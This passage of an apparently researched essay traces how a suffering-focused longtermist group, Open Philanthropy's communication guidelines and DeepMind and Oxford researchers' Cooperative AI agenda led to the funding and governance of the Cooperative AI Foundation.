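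Vollmer and colleagues therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. Researchers could share riskier texts among themselves as PDFs or online documents, which the group said it had already done successfully to raise awareness of s-risks. They said anyone who still wanted to argue for pessimism in public should go beyond academic norms in presenting the case against it. But nobody should lie or distort their views, and honesty came first if it conflicted with cooperation.

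The group's guidelines suggested talking about "quality of life" instead of suffering-focused views when discussing near-term suffering, because this might be more cooperative and more convincing. The Center for Emerging Risk Research later used the same phrase to describe its mission, but the phrase is common, so this doesn't prove that the funder was following the guidelines.

The other document came from Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked organisations more concerned about extinction to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He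 also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for example that future lives will be good on average.

Beckstead listed conflict involving advanced AI systems among the possible causes of a flawed future, so both sides could discuss it comfortably. He was more cautious about asking people to promote ideas for preventing astronomical harms, and recommended this only if the writer felt comfortable with it, the audience was likely to be receptive, and the writer followed the suffering-focused group's guidelines. Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and several prominent longtermists, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, endorsed his document.

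The group expected substantial benefits from the arrangement. Vollmer and colleagues mentioned regular research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to talent and large donors. They also warned that a reputation for dangerous pessimism could shut the group out of alignment work altogether. In its review of 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk predicted that its guidelines would increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited Open Philanthropy's new grant as an example.

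### The grant and the complaints

Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* records a grant of $1 million over two years, dated July 2019, with Beckstead as one of its two investigators. Spread evenly, this would have been $500,000 a year, about half of the group's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt "ambivalent" about the group's work because it believed that speculative, suffering-focused research could be counterproductive without careful communication. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the group, and other grantees in the area, to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share.

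Open Philanthropy was therefore paying partly for a change of emphasis. Simon Knutsson tried to find out whether it had also made the guidelines a condition of the grant. Knutsson had been a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute and was by then a PhD student in philosophy in Stockholm. In July 2019 Stefan Torges, one of the group's two directors, sent him both documents with a message, which Knutsson (2019) quotes. Torges accepted that the group would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he expected more widely read authors to take the group's perspective into account. He said the group had already given input on articles by 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Ord.

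Neither document was public at the time. Beckstead had written that his was not intended for publication, and the group wanted people to ask before passing theirs on. Knutsson thought it wrong for a funder and a grantee to coordinate privately on which moral views people should promote, especially as they also approached university researchers. He reports hearing that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Torges also asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper discusses a standard objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. The objection is that this view would justify destroying the world. Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could justify killing everyone to make room for happier beings.

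Knutsson gathered from a conversation with one of the group's managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. That autumn, he asked both organisations about this. He reports that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page. He also reports that Torges, replying for the group, said he couldn't share further information, and later that the group was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

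Knutsson is an interested party, since he had ended his affiliation with the group over the affair. Some of his evidence is his own recollection of private conversations, but the guidelines and the grant page support much of his account. The September version of the guidelines credits Beckstead as the source of a set of examples of unacceptable violence, so he contributed at least that passage. It seems clear that the grant and the guidelines were closely connected, but it remains unproven that the guidelines were a formal condition of the grant.

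The group accepted part of the criticism, writing in its review of 2019 that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. In *Our plans for 2020*, the version of that review on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, the group was still waiting to hear whether the supporters of Beckstead's document would agree to publication. In the EA Forum version, it said it was sharing both documents.

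A reader on the Forum raised a different objection, that the trade was one-sided. Someone who wanted a flourishing future already had reason to worry about astronomical suffering and lost little by mentioning it, whereas a suffering-focused writer had to cite arguments against their own moral view. The group replied that both documents recommended discussing moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The reader conceded that the arrangement might be fair but still saw a difference in what it asked of each side. The requests did differ, since Beckstead asked people to add a topic to their writing, while the group asked people to leave out or qualify a conclusion that some of them held.

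### The renaming

The Center on Long-Term Risk gave mostly practical reasons for changing its name in March 2020, though the change may look like part of the same effort. It had announced the plan in its review of 2019. One reason was that Britain restricts the use of the word "institute". The group also found "Foundational Research Institute" grandiose, and other people had told it so without being asked. Its other name, "Effective Altruism Foundation", described its activities poorly and was easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism, particularly after the move to Britain.

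The group cared how it appeared to outsiders, but neither of its old names mentioned suffering, so dropping them could not have hidden the topic.

### Plans for a field, a laboratory and an institute

By the end of 2020, the group wanted to bring in people who would never have joined a small organisation devoted to s-risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* details its plan to build a field around bargaining in artificial learners, a part of Clifton's agenda. The group hoped to recruit from the existing machine-learning community as well as from among longtermists. It planned to publish papers on the basic technical problems, finish a set of software tools for running experiments, and make grants to people doing similar work. It thought its own papers had to come first, to show potential grantees what sort of research it wanted.

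The group was also considering a separate machine-learning laboratory for multi-agent AI safety. A laboratory that did only machine learning might attract different applicants from the center's, and possibly more of them.

The group was also considering a university institute. It had mentioned laying the groundwork for one a year earlier and was now in contact with several universities. It wrote that such an institute would be "more prestigious than an independent research organization" and could attract different kinds of researchers. The institute might study the overlap between decision theory and AI. The group would have less freedom to choose its research there, so it intended to keep some of its work outside the institute.

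These plans show that the group sought academic legitimacy before the Cooperative AI Foundation existed, and that it expected the institutional setting to matter. They are weaker evidence that it tried to disguise s-risks. In the same document, the group named malevolence as its second focus area and proposed to study how AI systems might come to want to create suffering. It is unlikely to have publicized that project if it was trying to hide the subject.

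### Research that stayed unpublished

The group planned to evaluate the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, the group extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

In a note to the same review, the group went further than the guidelines, which had discouraged certain ways of talking about s-risks. It thought that drawing more attention to s-risks at all could be harmful. It said that much of its research therefore remained unpublished, which made it difficult to give an informative public review of its progress.

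It did not explain the danger in that note. One possibility is the worry from 2019 that readers might conclude extinction would be better. Another is that if threateners gain leverage by finding out what their targets fear most, publicizing the worst outcomes could show them what to threaten. This second explanation is an inference from the research on threats, though it resembles Clifton's warning about research on credible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk also said it had developed more considered views about how its work might backfire.

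The policy still allowed some communication. The group counted twelve published research reports in 2021 and ran two introductory seminars on s-risks with about 15 participants each. It was also considering podcasts and public talks once it had reviewed its communication strategy.

### Money, misuse or cooperation?

Money was clearly one reason for the change. The group said that it expected better access to donors, and its new funder said that it wanted a different emphasis. But the desire for funds explains the events of 2021 less well. By then the group relied heavily on the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which its own staff advised, so it had little reason to hide s-risks from its main supporter. Unpublished research is also hard to show to new donors. (The extension of the guidelines past the two years of the grant is ambiguous, because the group may have hoped for another one.)

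Fear of misuse better explains the unpublished research and the advice about extinction. Knutsson doubted that this fear was the only reason, since some of the people who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted moral views that could also justify mass killing for the sake of a better future. Beckstead partly addressed this by asking writers to highlight ideas that counter extremism, and the two documents condemn violence in almost the same words. But he did not ask anyone to say less about how valuable the future could be. Concern about violence alone would not explain this inequality, which more likely arose because the extinction-focused side had more money and more people.

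The group was interested in moral cooperation before it received the grant. The reading list in its guidelines includes essays by Brian Tomasik from 2013 and 2014 on compromise and on being nice to people with other values, and Gloor's mission page also stressed cooperation. The group therefore probably didn't invent the principle to please a funder. But cooperating also served its own interests, so it is impossible to tell from its behaviour in 2019 which motive was stronger. Cooperation is least convincing as an explanation for keeping the guidelines private, because people with different values can make an agreement in public.

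All three motives were reasons to research bargaining between AI systems, because a paper on that subject could be practical, appeal to people with other values, and avoid claiming that the future will be bad. The group had its own reasons for choosing the topic, but under the guidelines it was also the easiest part of the group's work to discuss. In the review of 2020, the group called this work "bargaining in artificial learners". A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported progress in "our work on Cooperative AI", including a paper that several of the researchers it had hired in 2020 wrote with Allan Dafoe.

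## Where did the name and programme of Cooperative AI come from?

By 2021 the suffering-focused group was calling part of its work "Cooperative AI", a name chosen by other people, most of them at DeepMind. Several of those people trained groups of learning programs. Dafoe had come to the subject through the study of war.

### Multi-agent research before 2019

Computer scientists have studied groups of interacting programs since the 1970s. Much of the early work simulated phenomena such as flocks of birds or segregated neighbourhoods. In the 1990s researchers began to use such groups to solve practical problems, like bidding in markets and sharing scarce resources. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus urged her colleagues to study programs whose interests partly conflict, as well as teams with a single goal. She sorted the problems by how many agents there are, how far their interests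 agree, whether they are people or machines, and how hard it is for them to communicate. Dafoe and colleagues organised their 2020 paper along similar lines.

Some of the DeepMind authors had been working on partly conflicting interests for several years by then. In 2017 Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and three colleagues published a paper on "sequential social dilemmas". Each state in the arms race described earlier makes a single choice, but agents in a sequential dilemma act over many steps in a simulated world, and no single action counts as cooperating. Agents that fish in a shared pond, for example, would have to learn to leave enough fish for the stock to recover. A 2018 paper by Edward Hughes, Leibo, Graepel, Kevin McKee and others reported that agents with an aversion to inequality could resolve dilemmas of this kind. Hughes, Leibo, Graepel and McKee were thus studying mixed motives before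 either agenda existed, and they later wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with four others.

But the field's most famous results were in games of pure conflict, such as chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, and there was a good technical reason for this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategy that does best against the most damaging opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, and there are efficient methods for finding it. Games with mixed motives have no such solution, and they raise problems of trust that do not arise in chess.

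Dafoe and colleagues thought this emphasis gave a poor picture of the world. They considered the simplest kind of game, in which two players have two options each. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations, or 144 if we ignore the order of the options. In the great majority of these games, the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

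This doesn't show how common pure conflict is in practice, since real situations may not be spread evenly over the 144 games. The authors believed it was rare there too, but didn't measure it. They did measure which topics researchers focused on, by sorting papers with keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counting citations. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They called the keywords a rough proxy, but the gap is large enough to support their modest conclusion that machine learning had neglected cooperation.

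### Dafoe's interest in cooperation

Dafoe started from four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, which he described in a governance agenda first drafted in July 2017. One is totalitarian rule that nobody can overthrow, because the rulers have lie detectors, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere. Another is war between great powers, which AI might start by making a first strike more tempting or by speeding up a crisis beyond human control. A third is superhuman AI whose goals do not match human values. The last is a slow loss of value through competition, in which everyone keeps giving up what they care about to stay powerful enough to survive.

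Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A laboratory that neglects safety to win a race keeps much of the benefit if all goes well but shares the danger with everyone. Each competitor might prefer that they all slow down but still have reason to hurry if the others do not. He concludes that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. The agenda has sections on race dynamics and on how to avoid or end a race, including verification and enforcement by third parties.

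None of the four is itself a risk of suffering, though totalitarianism or war could cause a great deal of it. But Dafoe was writing for people who prioritize extreme stakes, including, as he noted, the effective altruism community, so he and the suffering-focused group shared some readers in 2018.

Dafoe also studied threats as a political scientist. The 2020 annual report of GovAI, the Oxford centre he directed, lists two of his papers on coercion as forthcoming. One examines assurances, which are promises to leave a target alone if it complies with a threat. He and his co-authors tested their theory by asking Americans how they would respond to an imaginary dispute with China. Dafoe would therefore have been familiar with much of Clifton's material on war and credible threats, whether or not he had read the agenda.

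### Four abilities that make cooperation possible

Dafoe and colleagues organised their programme around four things that agents may need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrated each with a small game.

**Understanding** means predicting what others will do, or knowing the beliefs and preferences that explain their behaviour. Suppose researchers A and B are choosing between two problems. B prefers the first whatever A does, while A is happy with either as long as they work together. If both choose the first, each gets 1. If A chooses the second and B the first, A gets 0 and B gets 0.5. If A chooses the first and B the second, A gets −0.1, but would have got 1 by joining B.

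With these payoffs, A should choose the first problem only if the chance that B will choose it too is above about 52%. If A doesn't know what B likes, A may easily choose wrongly, and then both lose. Once A knows B's preferences, the difficulty disappears. In the paper's driving example, a car would benefit from knowing whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen the car.

**Communication** helps when knowing the payoffs is not enough. Suppose two hunters get 1 each if they hunt stag together. A hunter who tries it alone gets −1.2, and hunting hare always brings 0. Both know this, but each should hunt stag only if the other is more than about 55% likely to do the same. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both will hunt stag, because a hunter who expects the other to join has no reason to break their word.

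Talk is less useful in a game like Chicken, because one driver can announce that they will go straight and the other can pretend not to have heard. Delays are also a problem. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, so Washington and Moscow set up a hotline afterwards.

**Commitment** is needed when players have full information and still fail to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A player can solve the dilemma by making a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other's best reply is then to cooperate. Such conditional promises are hard to construct. Some American states have attempted one by agreeing to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have made the same promise, so a state that signs early gives up nothing if the rest refuse. In a pandemic,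 by contrast, a country that has promised to share medical supplies will be under great pressure to keep them for itself.

**Institutions** are sets of rules that shape everyone's behaviour, from informal norms to courts. They can work by linking one game to another. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance q of another, and that each player will stop cooperating for good if the other defects. Defecting then brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while continued cooperation brings a total of 1/(1 − q) on average, which is at least 1.5 when q is one third or more.

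AI researchers could also help design institutions, for example by using machine learning to set congestion charges or taxes. But Dafoe and colleagues pointed out that people may value a voting system partly because they can understand it. A learned system might lose their trust even if it produced better results.

The paper treats the last item on the list, institutions, as different in kind. Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills of an individual agent, whereas institutions change the game for everyone. The paper also reports a conjecture by James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war Clifton had used, that changing the game is the harder and more important problem.

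### Exclusion, collusion and coercion

A good part of the paper discusses the harm that better cooperation could do. The people who cooperate gain by definition, but others may lose. Reputation systems on hidden websites help drug dealers trust their customers. Firms that set prices by algorithm might learn to keep them high without discussing it, at their buyers' expense.

Coercion is harder to deal with, because it draws on the same abilities as cooperation. An agent that understands what others want also knows what they fear. As Clifton had also warned, commitment can make threats credible as well as promises. Cooperation often depends on coercion too, as when a contract works because a court will punish whoever breaks it. Competition between groups may even be a good way to teach cooperation within them, which would make it hard to train one skill without the other.

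The paper nevertheless proposed, for three reasons, that large and widely shared increases in cooperative ability usually make people better off. First, cooperation benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect. Second, improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched. Third, large cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic ones in the history of life and of human societies.

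Dafoe and colleagues called this a hypothesis, and their second reason, that destructive abilities often cancel through deterrence, is the most doubtful. Two extortionists can still carry out their threats when they are equally skilled. The paper's example was nuclear weapons, which it argued had made the leaders who have them much more careful with one another. A year earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk had used the Cold War to illustrate the danger of strategic threats. Both descriptions are accurate. Decades without nuclear war may reassure someone who cares about the average outcome, but they are less reassuring to someone who cares most about the worst outcome, because nuclear war nearly happened on a few occasions.

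The paper ends this discussion with the research questions of whether agreements that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments one party can make alone, and whether researchers could build tests of how readily an AI system resorts to threats. These questions are close to the suffering-focused group's concerns, but the group started from those concerns, while the paper includes the questions as a way to manage side effects.

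### Why "Cooperative AI"?

Dafoe and colleagues named the field after what its researchers hope to achieve, following other areas of AI such as safety, fairness and interpretability. They reasoned that such a name would help outsiders understand what the research is for and remind insiders of it. They rejected "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" because "these don't communicate the social goal of the research".

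This is an argument for relabeling, but they first applied it to research on multi-agent AI. They wanted people to recognize the social value of work that DeepMind and others were already doing, and they thought the old names hid it. Nothing in their discussion suggests that they also wanted to make research on suffering more acceptable.

They saw the change as more than a new name. They hoped to turn researchers from games like chess towards social dilemmas, and to develop a vocabulary shared with biologists, economists and political scientists. In their view, a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive, and these conversations weren't happening. They compared Cooperative AI and its neighbouring fields to biology and chemistry, arguing that calling biology "applied chemistry" doesn't help anyone do biology, even if it is true in a sense.

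Almost everyone is in favour of cooperation, so the name "Cooperative AI" carried a risk that "game theory" does not. It could attract everything people approve of and acquire what the authors called "an amorphous cloud of meaning". The precise scope they asked for excludes most of alignment, which they called a "vertical" problem because the machine should serve the person. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems between parties whose interests all count. But the scope also includes translation software, voting systems and tools for human collaboration, and they admitted that this might seem too broad. They answered that a field is a bet and not a set of topics. This reasonably describes how fields form, but it does little to help a funder decide whether a particular proposal belongs.

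### The workshop and the commentary in *Nature*

The name appears in a statement that the organisers of a workshop began sending to possible partners on 4 June 2020 and put online on 1 September. The workshop took place that December at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and Dafoe and colleagues prepared *Open Problems* for it. The paper's reference list almost certainly misdates the statement to September 2019, since it also dates a newspaper article about coronavirus apps to April 2019.

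According to GovAI, which helped to organise the event, the speakers included Fearon, Kraus, Kate Larson, Graepel, Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had worked with Leibo on how learning agents come to enforce norms. It was a respectable academic event, and a machine-learning student could have heard a leading theorist of war there without coming across the idea of astronomical suffering.

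The June statement gave bargaining more prominence than the paper did. The fourth ability it listed was "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions". The paper shortened this to "institutions" and gave bargaining one paragraph in that section, with some discussion of automated negotiation under communication. Bargaining was the centre of Clifton's agenda, so the paper was slightly further from that agenda than the statement had been.

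In May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel published *Cooperative AI*, a four-page commentary in *Nature*. Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had not co-written the longer paper but were thanked in it for their advice. The commentary begins with self-driving cars, which were getting better at handling the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other drivers and with pedestrians. In a passage reprinted by the Living Library, the authors connect this to "a kind of methodological individualism" in AI research, meaning the habit of studying one agent at a time.

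The authors also argued that researchers would have to work on cooperation directly. The University of Waterloo article *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarizes their case that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other research. They warned that systems that deal badly with people could disrupt personal and social relationships "in disastrous ways", and named roads, financial markets, mass communication and security systems as areas where this might matter.

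Rohin Shah highlighted the commentary in *Alignment Newsletter*. He described it as a proposal to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, whereas researchers had usually built autonomous systems for settings without other agents. Shah, who had been an early critic of Clifton's agenda, had joined DeepMind by then.

The commentary brought the argument to scientists who were unlikely to read a 35-page machine-learning workshop paper. It also accompanied the announcement of the foundation. On its website, GovAI credits the paper by Dafoe and colleagues with leading to the foundation's creation.

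### The two agendas compared

Both agendas concern agents that could do better by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues, like Clifton, wanted the work to start early, because they worried that widely used AI systems would lock in bad ways of interacting before anyone had studied better ones. But the two agendas were written to prevent different problems and persuade different readers.

| | Clifton's agenda | Dafoe and colleagues |
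|---|---|---|
| **Harm to be avoided** | Catastrophic conflict involving transformative AI | Missed joint gains and avoidable joint losses, from traffic jams to pandemics and war |
| **Agents considered** | Mostly very capable AI systems and the people who use them | People, machines and organisations in any combination, including present-day systems |
| **Methods** | Theories of war, game theory, experiments with learning agents, decision theory | Deep reinforcement learning, game theory, design of institutions, cryptography, tools for human users |
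| **Intended readers** | Longtermists, AI safety researchers and academics who might join the work | AI researchers in general, and social and natural scientists who study cooperation |
| **Place of threats** | Central, as a likely cause of the worst outcomes | One of several downsides, and sometimes a means of sustaining cooperation |
| **Place of suffering** | The group's reason for choosing the topic, stated in the preface | No discussion of suffering risks; the aim is joint welfare |

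The two programmes overlap most in their methods. Both draw on Fearon and Powell's work on why wars happen, Tennenholtz's on programs that read each other's code, and Hofstadter's on players who reason alike. A study of how two learning programs reach a binding agreement could appear in either programme unchanged.

The difference in readers also affected the topics. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to present Clifton's agenda at research organisations, on podcasts and at a conference for effective altruists. It could ask these audiences to think about decisions correlated across distant agents, one of Clifton's more speculative subjects. Dafoe and colleagues mention such ideas only in passing, as "radically cooperative" solution concepts, and devote far more space to language, teaching, norms and reputation. Someone who took up their programme could do a lot of useful work on problems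 that have little to do with extortion.

### What connected the two groups before 2021?

*Open Problems* contains very little trace of the suffering-focused group, though one might expect more if it were a disguised version of Clifton's agenda. Dafoe and colleagues cite several hundred works but nothing by Clifton, Gloor, Baumann, Oesterheld or Kokotajlo, and they thank none of them. In a footnote, they cite one agenda from the AI safety community, published by Andrew Critch and David Krueger in June 2020, because it partly concerns cooperation. Clifton's agenda had been public for a year and would have fitted in the same footnote.

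They may not have seen Clifton's agenda, but some of their advisers knew about the group's work. They thanked Shah, who had discussed the agenda in his newsletter, as well as Nick Bostrom and, with special emphasis, Toby Ord, who had both endorsed Beckstead's guidelines on discussing astronomical suffering. They could have left the agenda out to avoid an association with s-risks. It is at least as likely that the eight of them, writing on a very broad subject, cited what they knew best, which for most of them was multi-agent research.

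The clearest recorded contact was at the group's workshop near San Francisco in May 2019, three months before the first draft of *Open Problems*. Researchers from DeepMind and from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe worked, attended the two-and-a-half-day workshop. Participants gave the content an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 and said that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

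The group's review of 2019 doesn't name the workshop participants, so that sequence is only suggestive. The review describes them as researchers in AI safety and AI strategy, which fits Dafoe but also many of his colleagues. The DeepMind authors were mostly multi-agent specialists, and DeepMind had safety researchers who were more obvious people to invite. The group reported that its workshops that year had informed some participants' future work and had also helped it develop its own agenda. Ideas could therefore have passed from DeepMind and Oxford to Clifton as easily as the other way.

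The group had other links to GovAI. It moved to London partly to collaborate with researchers there and in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy supported both GovAI and the group's parent organisation. GovAI's report also lists a Stefan Torges as the first author of its 2020 submission to the European Commission on AI policy. He is probably the director of the same name at the suffering-focused group, though the report gives no affiliation. If so, at least one senior member of the group was working with Dafoe's centre in the year *Open Problems* came out. By 2021 the contact was certainly direct, since some of the group's researchers wrote a paper with Dafoe.

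The clearest signs of borrowing are in the suffering-focused group's work. Clifton's agenda includes the question of how deep reinforcement learners can learn to solve social dilemmas, a topic Leibo and Graepel had published on in 2017. The group later adopted the name "Cooperative AI" as well. Dafoe and his co-authors more likely developed their similar ideas in parallel. They had the technical problem from DeepMind's research and the theory of conflict from Dafoe's own discipline, and these can explain almost everything in their paper that resembles Clifton's agenda.

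The dates do not rule out some borrowing by Dafoe and colleagues too. They had a draft before Clifton's agenda was public, but they kept revising it for another 16 months, which gave them time to read the agenda and talk to people who had read it. The August 2019 draft would help settle this, particularly if it already contained the sections on commitment and coercion. The list of people who went to California that May would also help.

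## Who paid for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and who set it up?

In early May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which did not yet exist. It did so partly on the advice of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and three of that group's staff then helped set up the foundation. Dafoe and two of his co-authors on the *Nature* commentary held most of the seats on the first board.

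### The advice behind the commitment

The Center on Long-Term Risk started advising CERR on grants in 2021. In its review of that year, it listed three decisions that CERR had made partly on its recommendation: the $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, $3 million for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and an investment in Anthropic, a new AI company led by Dario Amodei, who had come from OpenAI.

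The group was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but dissatisfied that it had not compared causes and interventions systematically and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through people it already knew. The foundation was therefore probably a promising project that reached the group through its contacts, rather than the result of a broad search for the best way to reduce s-risks.

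The group also supplied people. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been one of its research fellows that year, joined the three staff members on the transition team. At the start of 2022, the group's operations team was still looking for a long-term way to run the foundation's operations. According to Open Charities, a site that republishes official data, the foundation became a registered charity in December 2022, 19 months after the announcement.

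The Center on Long-Term Risk relied on CERR, the funder it was advising. In December 2021 it had about 2.07 million Swiss francs in net assets and planned to spend 236,000 a month, so its assets would have lasted less than nine months. It wrote that its good financial position was mainly due to CERR, and that without CERR's continued support it "might face serious difficulties" in keeping up its work.

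An adviser in this position may be reluctant to argue against a project its main funder likes, but it also has a reason not to recommend large grants to anyone else. The group planned to spend about $3.1 million in 2022, so the commitment to the foundation could have paid for almost five years of the group's own work. The group's belief in the project explains the recommendation more easily than its financial interest does.

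### Did the paper or the advice create the foundation?

Ben Garfinkel, acting director of GovAI, the centre that Dafoe founded, wrote in its annual report for 2021 that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". He did not mention the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the Center's account of its own part did not mention the paper.

Both accounts can be true, because a new foundation needs a programme as well as a funder. The paper provided a name, a list of problems and authors whom other academics respected. CERR had the money, and its adviser had just announced plans to build a field around bargaining in artificial learners. The funding commitment came about five months after the paper.

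If Dafoe and his colleagues had never written the paper, the suffering-focused group would probably have continued with its own plans, which included a possible laboratory and university institute. CERR might well have paid for them, but recruiting a board like the foundation's would have been harder. If CERR had not existed, Dafoe could have tried other funders, such as Open Philanthropy, which already supported his centre but might not have offered $15 million within five months.

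Neither organisation explained in its report who had approached whom. Dafoe, an academic, may have taken his own idea to CERR, or CERR or its advisers may have gone to him looking for a respectable home for a concern they already had. Both organisations were writing partly for donors, so each had a reason to emphasise its own contribution.

CERR also funded GovAI, which raised $3.8 million in 2021. Garfinkel thanked CERR as one of GovAI's five funders but did not say how much it gave. Dafoe became GovAI's president that year, so he was president of one organisation that CERR supported and a trustee of another.

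### People with more than one role

In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Donnelly was the least known of them in AI research but had the most connections to the other organisations involved. He had co-founded CERR, which funded the foundation, and he chaired the board of CERR's adviser, the Center on Long-Term Risk. That board decided who led the Center.

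Several other people had links to more than one of these organisations, some of them at later dates:

| | Center on Long-Term Risk | The funder | Cooperative AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruairi Donnelly** | Chair of the board in 2021 | Co-founder | Trustee until June 2025 |
| **Jesse Clifton** | Author of the 2020 agenda and a research lead | Grantmaking officer | Trustee since June 2025 |
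| **Lewis Hammond** | Research fellow in 2021 | None known | Transition team, now research director |
| **Allan Dafoe** | Co-author of a paper with its researchers | President of GovAI, which it funded | Trustee, and chair until May 2025 |
| **Dario Amodei** | None known | Head of Anthropic, in which it invested | Trustee until March 2025 |
| **Vincent Conitzer** | Co-author of Caspar Oesterheld, whom its fund supported | Head of a laboratory it funded | Head of a laboratory it funded, and now an adviser |

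A joint paper is normal academic work, but someone who helps run both a funder and its grantee can affect where money goes. Three of the five board members, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, had no known role at the funder, so Donnelly could not have controlled the board alone or with Amodei.

Amodei's seat also raises a possible conflict of interest. The EA Forum lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B, two early funding rounds, among the funder's investments. The funder therefore had a financial interest in a company that builds the kind of AI systems whose conflicts the foundation wants to prevent. Such an interest could make a foundation slower to support research critical of the company, though there is no sign that it affected any grant.

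### Three ways of stating the purpose

The Center on Long-Term Risk described its purpose in 2021 as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering". CERR said it supported research on improving future generations' quality of life. The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission was to support research that would make advanced AI systems better at cooperating, for the benefit of all humanity.

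These purposes overlap but are far from identical. Preventing astronomical suffering would improve the lives of future generations, but so would curing diseases. Better cooperation between AI systems might serve both purposes, or it might only bring smaller benefits, such as smoother traffic. Someone could therefore agree with the foundation's mission but completely disagree with the ethics of the group that recommended the money.

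The foundation's legal purposes are also broad: to advance education and research, especially on cooperation in AI, and to protect the public's health and safety by promoting safe AI. The trustees have to spend the money on these purposes, so they could not use the charity to fund whatever the Center on Long-Term Risk preferred. But they could support a great deal of research on threats and bargaining failures.

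Some of the group's concerns appear in the foundation's description of its work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) includes a vision of a future in which AI helps people cooperate and "the worst cooperation failures involving AI are avoided". On its website, the foundation warns that the ability to keep beneficial agreements could also be used to make coercive threats, and says it wants to advance cooperative abilities faster than harmful ones. The suffering-focused group reported working on this idea in 2021, in the hope of influencing the foundation's benchmarks. Dafoe and colleagues had also discussed the danger of coercion, so the foundation may have taken the concern from either source.

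The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the EA Forum describes its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict (for example through Cooperative AI), preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. These aims show that it supports Cooperative AI because it worries about catastrophic conflict, a reason its 2021 statement did not reveal. Conflict and malevolence were also priorities of the Center on Long-Term Risk at the end of 2020. The funder may have arrived at them independently, but it was taking the group's advice, so the group's influence is a more natural explanation.

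### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant went to a new laboratory led by Conitzer, the computer scientist who developed safe Pareto improvements with Oesterheld. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, it would give $500,000 to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and CERR would provide another $3 million. The lab's goal was to develop a version of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation.

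This was close to the suffering-focused group's own interests. Its fund for outside researchers also gave Oesterheld a scholarship in 2021 for graduate studies in computer science. Conitzer's laboratory could do much of what the group had wanted from a university institute, without the group having to run it.

CERR gave the laboratory six times as much as the foundation did. CERR could thus support professors without the foundation, although the laboratory did use the new field's name. The foundation's accounts also record £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon in 2023, which may have been part of the original $500,000 or a further grant.

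### Where the funder's money came from

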